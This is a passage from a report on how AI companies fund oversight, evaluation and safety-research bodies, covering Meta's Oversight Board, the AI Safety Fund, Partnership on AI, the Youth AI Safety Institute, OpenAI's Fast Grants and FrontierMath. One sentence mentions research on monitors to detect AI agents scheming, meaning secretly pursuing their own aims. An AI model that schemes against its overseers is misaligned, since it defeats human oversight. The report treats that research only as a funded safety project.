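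This record counts against the idea that Meta's money had silenced the board, but it does not rule out influence. Most of the criticism came from the board's regular work, such as its rulings and the advice on fact-checking that Meta had requested. Its silence in 2025 mostly concerned scandals that no case had brought before it. A board worried about its funding might do its required work honestly and still avoid volunteering an opinion. The board did more than it had to at least once. In September 2026, its co-chairs issued a statement after Meta announced a test of its replacement for fact-checking in 16 Latin American countries (Oversight Board, 2026). But by then the top-up had secured the board's operations through 2028.

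Financial insecurity could also have made the board tougher. A body that hopes to oversee AI companies has to convince the public that it is independent of Meta, and harsh rulings help. The 2026 pattern would then reflect the influence of money, but in the opposite direction from the one Klonick described.

Meta can pressure the board through the cases it refers as well as through the budget. Platformer's sources said that Meta had been sending the board fewer cases and policy questions in recent months. The board still has plenty of user appeals to choose from, but fewer referrals give it less say over the questions Meta finds difficult. They also make it easier for Meta to argue that the board has become too expensive for what it does.

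Supporters of the board often cite how many of its recommendations Meta follows. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta "implemented" about 75% of more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025. According to Engadget, the board says Meta has agreed to *at least some* changes in response to 75% of the recommendations, which is a weaker claim and probably closer to the truth. That figure would include recommendations that Meta adopted only in small part.

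Meta also has some say in when a recommendation counts as complete. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declared one recommendation on transparency complete, citing the detail in its existing reports, which it planned to expand. That may have been reasonable, but Meta was assessing its own compliance.

Even a perfect count would not settle whether the board is independent, because the share measures how Meta responds to advice and the worry is about what advice the board gives. A timid board that asked only for changes Meta was happy to make would score close to 100%, perhaps much higher than a fearless one. A single figure for five years also can't show whether the board began to ask for less as its budget shrank. To find out, somebody would have to grade the severity of each recommendation without knowing its date, and allow for changes in the kinds of cases that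 reached the board. Even that analysis would leave out the cases the board chose not to take.

### The end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States

Meta's third-party fact-checking programme paid news organisations, including Reuters, and specialist groups to check posts spreading on its platforms. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States, arguing that the company's past moderation had led to "too much censorship". Many observers saw the change as an attempt to placate conservatives and the incoming Trump administration.

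The partners had little time to prepare. Meta had already replaced them by 23 April, when the board published its rebuke less than four months after the announcement. Some may have had contracts that entitled them to payment for longer, but they were suppliers to Meta, with no trust holding money for them.

The loss would have hurt some partners far more than others. Reuters is a global news agency with many other customers, whereas a small non-profit might have hired most of its staff for the programme.

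Meta dropped all its American fact-checking partners at once, which probably made the money harder to replace. They would have had to approach the same foundations in the same months, probably with similar applications. An evaluator that loses a sponsor because of its own report would at least not have to compete with every other evaluator for a replacement.

The effect on users is better documented. Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's, in which users write and rate short comments that add context to posts. Users published about 900 notes in the system's first six months in the United States, or roughly five a day, according to Tech Brew. Over the same period, professional fact-checkers labelled about 35 million posts in the European Union, where the old programme was still running.

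The gap is large partly because the two figures measure different things. Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim, so 35 million labelled posts do not mean 35 million fact-checks. Community Notes was also new, while the European programme was well established. But published notes also have weaker consequences. Meta confirmed to the board that a note does not penalise the poster or reduce the post's reach. None of these figures measures how many fact-checkers lost their jobs.

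Meta dropped the fact-checkers when its politics and strategy changed. They checked users' posts rather than the company's conduct, so going easier on Meta could not have saved the programme. The cuts to the board may have a similar cause. Platformer linked them to Meta's shift towards automated moderation and its need to save money for AI infrastructure. A sponsor can therefore cut funding for reasons other than punishing criticism, and a recipient that softens its reports to keep such a sponsor may lose both the money and its reputation.

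The board has been luckier than the American fact-checkers. When Platformer reported that the board's funding might stop after 2028, the board had 33 months left, and the trust already held part of the money for that period. That should be enough time for an organisation to replace the money if the sponsor keeps paying in full until the end and the organisation is free to look for other customers. But Meta has already reduced its payments and still controls whether the board can work for anyone else.

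Meta kept its fact-checking programme outside the United States running in 2025 but said that it eventually planned to introduce Community Notes worldwide. Fact-checkers there have known since then that the work may end, but not when, which makes it hard for a director to decide whether to offer somebody a two-year contract. In September 2026, Meta chose Latin America for its test of Community Notes. The German financial site FinanzNachrichten reported in *Meta* (2026) that the Oversight Board saw benefits for free expression in the new system but also warned of risks. European fact-checkers may be somewhat safer, because Facebook and Instagram have signed an EU code on disinformation that has required annual audits since July 2025.

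## Intermediary bodies funded by several AI companies

Meta can put the Oversight Board's future in doubt because it is the board's only funder. One remedy is for several companies to pay into a common fund and let an intermediary body choose who receives the money. No single company then controls the budget, and researchers who study a company's products do not depend on that company alone for their grants.

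### What pooling is meant to achieve

In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created. OpenAI said its money would not influence how the fund selected projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the total, £5.6 million out of more than £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and others also contributed. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

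Pooling protects a researcher by limiting how much funding one company can withdraw. Suppose four companies each put $2.5 million into a $10 million fund, and a research group receives $500,000 from it. The group then publishes a paper that angers one of the four. If that company had funded the group directly, it could have withheld the entire next $500,000. As a member of the pool, it can only leave, which makes the next round a quarter smaller. If every grant is cut by the same proportion, the group loses $125,000. Leaving would also hurt every other grantee, which is hard to justify in public.

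But the fund's administrator, who chooses the next grantees, would lose $2.5 million. Much of the renewal pressure therefore moves from the researchers to the administrator, who may start to avoid applicants likely to cause trouble. Those applicants would receive an ordinary rejection letter and would not be told the real reason.

Pooling should also make income steadier. If each of the four companies had a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance of losing all four that year would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The chance of losing at least one would be 59%, so partial cuts would be common. But the companies might leave together, and if they always did, the chance of losing all four would be 20%.

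### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund started with more than $10 million from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's launch announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, did not break the total down by contributor.

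The fund was meant mainly to pay for new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Earlier in 2023, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. The promise gave the companies a public reason to contribute that year but did not oblige them to contribute again.

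The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that had worked on problems such as climate, food systems and disaster risk since 1997, administered the fund. It had support from an advisory committee of independent experts, people with grant-making experience and experts from AI companies, so the companies had a say in the process from the start. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian also promised to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. Still, the Meridian staff who ran the process did not work for an AI company.

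The fund awarded its first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached, rather than through an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* did not give the number or value of the grants. It said the fund would support research only on versions of models that companies had already deployed, so grantees could not use the money to look for faults in a model before its release.

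For the second round, the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The last call closed in January 2025, according to an early version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who had received over $5 million between them, an average of at least $450,000 each. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works towards its own aims. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Both projects could easily produce results that are unwelcome to a sponsor.

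Meridian shut down between the January deadline and the December announcement. The Forum dates Meridian's closure announcement to June 2025, but Meridian Institute (2025) published the notice on 12 May. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said, "The reality is that we're out of runway." Meridian said that a shrinking supply of projects, recent changes in policy and the funding climate for American non-profits had worsened its already weak finances. It laid off most of its staff and planned to finish winding down by the end of September. The closure also affected the Lacuna Fund, for which Meridian was the secretariat.

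These causes had little to do with AI companies. No sponsor had withdrawn, and the fund still had money to give away. But Meridian presumably could not use money meant for grantees to keep itself running, and the notice stressed how much unrestricted funding can help an organisation in difficulty. A pooled fund with eight contributors can therefore still depend on a single organisation that none of them has committed to sustaining.

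Grant applicants who met the January deadline waited more than ten months for the public announcement, and the handover probably accounts for some of the delay. The Forum did not say when it told the winners or paid them. A small group with six months of reserves could not have held a post open for more than ten months.

The loss of Meridian also weakened the separation between companies and grantees. The Forum took over the fund, so the companies' own association now manages money for research on the companies' models. The Forum had described the fund as independently administered but now says it manages the fund directly. A copy of the AI Safety Fund's notice about the transfer presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as a strength. That connection may well help the Forum spot urgent problems, since company staff often see them first. It also gives the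 companies a closer view of who is applying for grants and what the applicants hope to find.

There is no public evidence that the Forum has rejected a proposal because it threatened a member. The 11 grants don't show whether this has happened, because the Forum referred only to a "rigorous review process" and did not say who made the final choice, or whether Meridian had made it before closing. The next grants will be a clearer test. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. Narrow projects make sense for a small remainder, but whoever decides what counts as a bottleneck has a lot of influence over what researchers study.

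The remainder is probably small. If the fund raised $10 million and spent $5 million on the second round, the other $5 million had to cover the first round, Meridian's costs and all spending since. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the Forum gives both totals as minimums.

No public record shows that anyone has replenished the fund. In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed the fund at "$10 million+", the same figure as at launch, with essentially the same contributors. AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, an unsigned news summary, reports one later payment, $1 million from OpenAI's non-profit in 2024. This was more likely part of the original pledge than new money, since the total did not change. The sponsors may still add to the fund, but researchers cannot count on another large round.

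OpenAI and Microsoft were still willing to pool funding in February 2026, when both contributed to The Alignment Project, where a government body selects what to fund. Such a body is less likely than a consultancy to run out of money, but a change of government could alter its priorities.

### Partnership on AI

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, universities and charities together to write guidance on subjects such as AI-generated media and the effects of AI on workers, has lasted much longer. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft originally supported it with multi-year grants, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The figures below come from tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

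| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5m | $0.8m | $6.6m |
| 2018 | $10.2m | $3.0m | $13.9m |
| 2019 | $6.1m | $7.2m | $12.8m |
| 2020 | $7.7m | $8.5m | $12.0m |
| 2021 | $6.0m | $8.5m | $9.6m |
| 2022 | $6.6m | $8.0m | $8.1m |
| 2023 | $6.5m | $8.0m | $6.6m |
| 2024 | $9.0m | $8.4m | $7.2m |

In its first two years, Partnership on AI took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million. It then ran deficits for five years in a row, totalling $7.3 million. These deficits were probably less serious than they look. As with Redwood, the early revenue may have included pledges meant for later years, in which case some of the deficits were planned spending of the founders' money. The early money gave the organisation several years to find other income, and it had a surplus again in 2024.

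Companies still provided 53% of Partnership on AI's income in 2025, and philanthropy provided 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The tax filings do not separate gifts by companies from gifts by foundations, so they cannot show how that share has changed. The founders' grants suggest, but do not establish, that companies once provided more than they do now.

The filings contain a rough measure of dependence on large donors. American charities report a "public support percentage", which covers five years and excludes anything a private donor gave above 2% of the charity's total support. In Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the threshold was about $700,000 per donor. The amounts above that threshold came to $15.0 million, or 43% of all support. The public support percentage was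 52.4%, up from 50.4% in the previous year's return. Partnership on AI had therefore become slightly less dependent on its largest donors, but the measure treats large foundations and large companies alike, so it does not show the balance between them.

Partnership on AI treats "primary" corporate funding as general operating support, which means that a company cannot earmark it for a particular programme or receive goods or services in return. A sponsor that objected to the organisation's project on AI-generated media, for example, could not withdraw this funding from that project alone and would have to reduce its support for the whole organisation. The word "primary" leaves open the possibility that companies also give money on other terms.

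The rule does not protect the following year's income. Each company that joins as a partner contributes annually, so the organisation must secure small renewals every year instead of relying on the multi-year commitment it had from its founders. It is not public whether any of the largest corporate donors still make multi-year commitments.

Companies also have formal power through Partnership on AI's board, where the bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit representatives. The board approves the overall strategy but does not decide the outcome of individual projects. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions would rule out such a board for an embedded evaluator. The arrangement is easier to defend at Partnership on AI, which mostly writes guidance and does not grade its sponsors' products. However, its guidance covers how those companies should document and release their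 models, and their directors could discourage a line of work when the board considers strategy, without changing a finished report.

All six founding companies were still listed as partners in the 2025 annual report. Nine years is a long time for six competitors to stay in one organisation, although the list does not show how much each of them pays.

A rough calculation suggests that Partnership on AI could survive losing one of its corporate funders. If six companies had contributed equally to 53% of its 2024 revenue, each would have paid about $0.8 million, slightly more than that year's surplus. The actual contributions are probably less equal, so losing a large contributor could leave a much bigger gap. If every company left and the foundations stayed, the organisation would be short by about $4.1 million a year. Its net assets would cover that shortfall for about 21 months if it could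 spend all of them.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The Youth AI Safety Institute has a more serious conflict of interest, because it publishes ratings of products made by companies connected with its sponsors. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for advising parents about films and apps, launched it on 5 May 2026. The institute is modelled on independent crash-testing of cars. Duffy (2026), in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, reported that it would start with an annual budget of $20 million.

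Common Sense Media's launch announcement (2026) listed Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation as "industry-related" funders. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from OpenAI. The other backers included the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation has since joined them. The institute says it is solely responsible for its tests and has complete editorial independence over what it publishes. Current employees of a funder cannot sit on its board of advisers, but former employees of other AI companies can. One adviser, John Giannandrea, previously led AI work at Apple and Google.

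Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* acknowledges that some funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute make products that the institute tests. In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Hendrix (2026) raised this as an objection with Bruce Reed, who runs Common Sense Media's AI work. Hendrix said that the national institutes that test AI often involve companies too, but are governmental or close to it and usually rely less on corporate money.

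Reed answered that Common Sense Media had been rating technology companies' products for many years and said of those companies, "we get yelled at all the time." He said the funders were a diverse group and had no say in the tests or in what the institute published. He thought it would be great if a government did the work, but that the current American government was not inclined to do it. He asked people to judge the institute by its ratings.

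| Product | Company | Rating | Does the company or its foundation fund the institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Moderate risk | Yes |
| ChatGPT-5 | OpenAI | High risk | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation |
| Gemini for schools | Google | High risk | Not listed |
| Grok | xAI | Unacceptable risk | Not listed |
| ChatGPT for Teens (October 2026) | OpenAI | Unacceptable risk | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation |

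Hendrix reported in May that Common Sense Media itself produced the first four ratings. Claude, a funder's product, received the mildest. Funding may have influenced that rating, but Claude may also have been safer for children, or a company with a decent rating may be more willing to pay for more ratings. OpenAI's product did no better than Google's. Four products are too few to separate these explanations, and the date the funding talks began is not public.

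The rating of ChatGPT for Teens is more useful evidence because the institute issued it after the OpenAI Foundation became a funder. The institute sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. Its testers linked a dozen of these accounts to parents' accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, child psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis response. ChatGPT for Teens gave a hotline number in reply to 23% of them, compared with 33% for the version teenagers used before August.

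OpenAI disputed the findings, saying the testers might have started before the parental controls were fully active, which can take a few hours after a parent links an account. The institute stood by the report and replied that it had checked with OpenAI beforehand that the features had fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. It also urged OpenAI to restrict the product to adults until it had fixed the problems. OpenAI may be right about the alerts, but this delay would not obviously explain the fall in hotline referrals.

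An organisation afraid of this funder would be unlikely to have given the funder's product for teenagers the same rating as Grok. The rating does not show how the institute would treat Anthropic, or how it would act shortly before a funding renewal. A body that wants to be known for crash-testing also needs some products to fail its tests early on, much as the Oversight Board needs to issue harsh rulings if it hopes to work for AI companies.

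Common Sense Media and OpenAI have political as well as financial ties. In January 2026, four months before the launch, they agreed to support a single ballot measure on children's AI safety in California instead of their two competing ones (Common Sense Media, 2026). Common Sense Media wrote the merged text, which included independent safety audits and enforcement by the state's attorney general. The agreement may have been good for children, but it also made OpenAI a political ally of the institute's parent shortly before the institute would have to grade OpenAI's products. Reed says that the institute itself will not campaign.

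Neither the length of the funders' commitments nor the amount each gives is public. The institute's $20 million annual budget could come from one-year gifts or five-year pledges. Its parent, Common Sense Media, may be able to cover some of a shortfall, since it gets only half of its funding from philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*, but it has not said that it would.

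### How the three bodies compare

| | AI Safety Fund | Partnership on AI | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of support | A pool raised in 2023, with no known renewal | Multi-year grants at first; partner companies now contribute annually | Not public |
| Sponsors | Four AI companies and four philanthropic contributors | Six founding companies; now a mix of companies and foundations | Three industry-related funders and at least eight others |
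| Who selects the work | Meridian with advisers until 2025; now the Frontier Model Forum | Its own organisation, within a strategy approved by a board that is half corporate | The institute |
| If one sponsor leaves | Little changes, unless the sponsor still owes part of its pledge | It loses one contribution, which reserves could probably cover for a time | Unknown, because the funders' shares are not public |

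Partnership on AI is the most financially secure of the three, since it has both reserves and regular income. The Youth AI Safety Institute has the largest budget but has published the least about how long it will last. It is also the most independent on paper, with no sponsor on its advisory board. The AI Safety Fund began with a reasonable separation between sponsors and grantees but lost much of it when its administrator effectively went bankrupt. Having more sponsors would not have prevented this.

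The sponsors of these bodies overlap. Google and Microsoft helped found both Partnership on AI and the AI Safety Fund, and Anthropic supports both the fund and the institute. OpenAI or its foundation has paid into the fund, the institute and The Alignment Project, and OpenAI is a partner of Partnership on AI. A research group with grants from two of these bodies may therefore have fewer independent sources of income than its accounts list. If OpenAI had a bad financial year, several of the bodies could lose funding at the same time.

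Secrecy about funding terms also makes retaliation hard to detect. If the OpenAI Foundation disappeared from the institute's list of funders in 2027, it might have withdrawn because of the report on ChatGPT for Teens, or its gift might have been for one year only. Outsiders could not tell which without a published end date.

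## Grants and commissions from a single AI company

An AI company can stop funding outside researchers as easily as it can stop funding an oversight body. The loss usually does less damage, because most of the researchers work at universities or have other funders, whereas the Oversight Board has only Meta. A company that funds one of an organisation's many projects cannot threaten to close the organisation, but it can help decide which project the organisation takes on. It can have more control when it commissions a particular product. OpenAI commissioned a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, owned most of the problems in it, and had a contract that kept the company's role secret until after the benchmark's launch.

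### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million for research on how to keep AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes the programme as a partnership with Eric Schmidt, who had also put money into the AI Safety Fund. Grants were to range from $100,000 to $2 million, and university groups, non-profits and individual researchers could apply. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants did not need experience in the field.

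The programme came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up that July. Aschenbrenner (2023) announced the launch in *Superalignment Fast Grants* on 14 December, with an application deadline of 18 February. OpenAI promised to answer within four weeks of the deadline and told applicants it aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval. On that timetable, most grantees would have had their money by mid-April 2024. In May, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

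The 2024 tax return of OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is the best public record of where the money went. It lists 14 payments labelled as Superalignment research grants to 13 American institutions, totalling $4.93 million.

| Recipient | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
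| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St Louis | $133,000 |

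EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, was the only recipient outside academia. The median payment was $215,000, and every payment was less than half the advertised maximum. The end of the team clearly did not cancel the programme. However, the return lists payments but not the amounts promised, so it cannot be used to confirm that every grantee received the full award.

The other $5.07 million is harder to trace, though some of it went abroad. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced an award in November 2024, six months after the team closed. But OpenAI's non-profit reported no grants to foreign organisations that year, so either another body paid Oxford or the grant was paid in a different year. The non-profit also reported no grants to individuals, so its figures exclude any fellowships OpenAI paid directly to students.

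Schmidt may account for the gap. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation. Nobody has confirmed this, but it could explain the figures in two ways. Schmidt Futures might have paid the missing half directly to grantees. Or it might have given its half to OpenAI's non-profit, which received $5.02 million in contributions in 2023 and only $4,433 in 2024, and the non-profit then passed it on. In that case, the payments in the table were largely Schmidt's money, and the company's own share is hard to trace. The return does not name the donors, so neither explanation can be checked against it.

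### Whether a second round followed

OpenAI's non-profit does not appear to have paid for a second round of Fast Grants in 2025. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that $40.5 million went to 208 non-profits through its programme for community organisations. That leaves roughly half a million dollars for everything else, far too little for another round. The company could still have made research grants from its own accounts, which the non-profit's filings do not cover.

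The same sum limits how much the non-profit can have paid in later instalments on the first round. OpenAI had told applicants that it might pay some multi-year grants annually, after a light review of progress. If the awards in the table were only the first of several equal instalments, the next instalments would have cost nearly $5 million in 2025. Most of the awards were therefore probably single payments, unless another body paid the later instalments.

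OpenAI has supported at least one safety organisation more than once. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page for grant-seekers that compiles tax data, lists two payments of $333,333 in successive filings to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Because that is an odd sum for a complete grant, the payments were probably instalments of a $1 million award over three years. Duke University received the same amount twice for work that included research on AI and morality, but Duke does not appear in the 2024 return.

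The non-profit's finances would have made any promise of renewal hard to rely on. In 2024 it took in $0.7 million and spent $7.8 million. Its net assets fell from $21.1 million to $14.0 million, less than two years' spending at that rate. Then OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left it with a stake in the company valued at about $130 billion. That month it pledged $25 billion without a time frame. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it promised to give away at least $1 billion over the following year. A researcher who won a grant in 2024 could not have predicted either that year's deficit or the later gain. Most of the new money is not for research on AI alignment.

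### What the Fast Grants asked of researchers

OpenAI attached light conditions to its grants. It asked for a short email every quarter and a write-up at the end, usually the papers themselves, and it expected grantees to make their results public. Grantees therefore seem to have been much freer to publish than OpenAI's outside assessors, who need its written approval. Individual agreements could differ from the published guidance, however. OpenAI expected to treat most grants to universities as gifts, which generally come with fewer obligations than research contracts.

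OpenAI also limited indirect costs at universities to 10% of a project's direct costs. Indirect costs are shared expenses such as buildings and administration. On the median payment of $215,000, a university could have kept at most about $20,000 for them. The limit directs more money to research, but other funding has to cover the rest of the institution's indirect costs. Universities can usually manage that, but a small non-profit that accepted several grants on such terms could have plenty of projects and still be unable to pay for basic administration such as accounting.

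The fellowships were more precarious. OpenAI said they were for one year "in the first instance" and that it hoped to continue the programme if it went well. A doctorate takes several years, so a student who changed subject for the fellowship would need other support to finish. Five months after announcing the fellowships, OpenAI dissolved the team that included the people most likely to argue for a second year.

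OpenAI invited grantees to a private online group with its researchers and planned to hold office hours for them. Student grantees could learn a lot from this contact, but it also made OpenAI a likely source of references and jobs, so they might avoid offending the company even after the grant money had run out.

### Programmes since then

OpenAI chose the Fast Grants recipients itself, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute oversees selection for The Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says that Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that matches funders with scientific projects, is helping administer OpenAI's contribution. The institute offers researchers up to £1 million each, and the first round averaged about £450,000 per project.

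OpenAI had little opportunity to influence that first round. Anthropic had backed the fund from its launch in July 2025, according to UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), but OpenAI's contribution became public at the same time as the first awards. Later rounds will be a harder test of independence, because the institute will know who its contributors are when it chooses recipients. A second round was due to open in summer 2026, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

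The institute has its own reasons to stay on good terms with these companies, since it also tests their unreleased models. But governments, including those of Canada and Australia, also support the fund, and a researcher who criticises OpenAI can apply again without going through OpenAI.

Anthropic selects the recipients of its funding itself. In July 2024 it invited outside organisations to apply for funding to build evaluations of AI models. One of its priorities was tests for the "AI Safety Levels" in its own safety policy, which set out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The company's policy therefore determined what these tests should measure, though they may be valuable to everyone. Anthropic also gives researchers free credits for using its models in safety work. The credits can make an experiment affordable, but they do not cover researchers' living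 costs.

The Anthropic Fellows Program, announced in late 2024, pays people to do safety research for several months with mentors from the company's staff. The first fellows were to receive $2,100 a week for six months, plus about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs. Anthropic has since recruited further cohorts, so the programme appears to have outlasted OpenAI's fellowship. However, each fellowship still lasts only a few months, and some fellows have gone on to work for Anthropic. The programme resembles a training scheme run by a future employer more than support for an independent organisation.

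| Programme | Amount | Term | Who selects | Main restrictions | Publication | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10m with Schmidt; $100,000 to $2m each | One year for fellowships; varied for grants | OpenAI | Safety of superhuman AI; 10% limit on universities' indirect costs | Grantees expected to make results public | None visible in the non-profit's 2025 giving |
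| OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project | $7.5m; the fund gives up to £1m per grant | Unclear | UK AI Security Institute | Research on AI alignment | Unclear | Second round planned; no known further pledge by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's funding for outside evaluations | No total in the announcement | Varies by project | Anthropic | Safety evaluations and tools for building them | Unclear | Unclear |
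| Anthropic's researcher credits | Free use of its models | Unclear | Anthropic | Safety and alignment research | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $2,100 a week plus research costs in the first round | Six months in the first round | Anthropic | Safety research with Anthropic mentors | Public papers are the usual aim | Later cohorts, but not a promise to any fellow |

### The FrontierMath commission

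FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and released it in November 2024, when the best AI models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. The first version of the paper introducing it did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch updated the paper around the same time to thank OpenAI for its support.

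The acknowledgement left out what OpenAI had received. In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to the problems, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

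Epoch then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems that formed the core of the benchmark. It owned them and had access to both the problems and their solutions. Epoch was preparing another 50 problems for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the answers, so that Epoch could check the company's results. OpenAI had also agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the material.

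No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement, but a company that can study a test in advance has an advantage over its competitors. It can see what kinds of reasoning the test requires and measure its progress privately. The public had taken o3's score as a result on an independent test, without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers.

The secrecy also affected the mathematicians, because disclosure came only after their work was finished, when they could no longer choose whether to take part. Some might have been happy to write problems for OpenAI, and others might have refused or asked for more money. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had told her they did not know that OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

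Epoch promised to tell future contributors from the start about funding and access to data. When it produced a harder set of problems in 2025, also with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the arrangement and kept 20 of the problems from the company. In April 2025, it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different set-up or a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score therefore did not prove the original claim false, but it was unfavourable to OpenAI. Its publication suggests that the commission had not stopped Epoch from reporting such results, though by then Epoch also had a reputation to repair.

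Before the first mathematician started work, Epoch needed the right to name OpenAI as its sponsor and a set of problems that OpenAI could not see. The length of OpenAI's funding had little to do with what went wrong. No one has shown that Epoch needed a renewal to survive, and a five-year contract with the same secrecy clause would have left the contributors just as misled.

### One-off grants compared with core funding

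*Core funding* pays for an organisation as a whole, including its permanent staff, and usually continues from year to year. The organisation can decide what to study, but losing the money can threaten its survival. A one-off project grant gives the sponsor a say in the subject from the beginning, but only one or two people may lose their jobs when it ends.

Suppose a university group spends $2 million a year, nearly all of it on salaries and existing projects, and has $100,000 free for new work. An AI company offers it $200,000 for one year to study a subject on the company's list. The grant would provide only 9% of the group's income, so losing it would be a minor problem, but it would provide two-thirds of the money for new work. If the company instead gave $1 million a year in unrestricted core funding, the group could choose its own subjects but would lose a third of its income if the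 company left.

The share of an organisation's income that comes from a sponsor is therefore a good guide to whether the sponsor can endanger the organisation, but a poor guide to its influence over the research. A small grant matters most when the rest of the budget is already committed, which is common in universities. A group that built up a series of one-off grants from the same company would depend on it almost as much as if it had core funding, but without the freedom to choose its subjects.

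Sponsors can influence people they never fund. Oxford put the acceptance rate for OpenAI's Fast Grants below 2%, and at least 14 institutions won awards, which implies more than 700 applications. Writing an application may lead a researcher to read new papers or find new collaborators. Some rejected applicants probably carried on with the subject, which served OpenAI's aim of bringing new people into the field. Others will have lost several weeks they could have spent on their own ideas.

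Even a one-off programme can create pressure to secure renewal. OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowships, which gave students a reason to think about a second year without promising them one. Companies have less reason to offer core funding than project grants, because they cannot point to a particular paper that core funding produced.

### Whether companies favour commercially useful research

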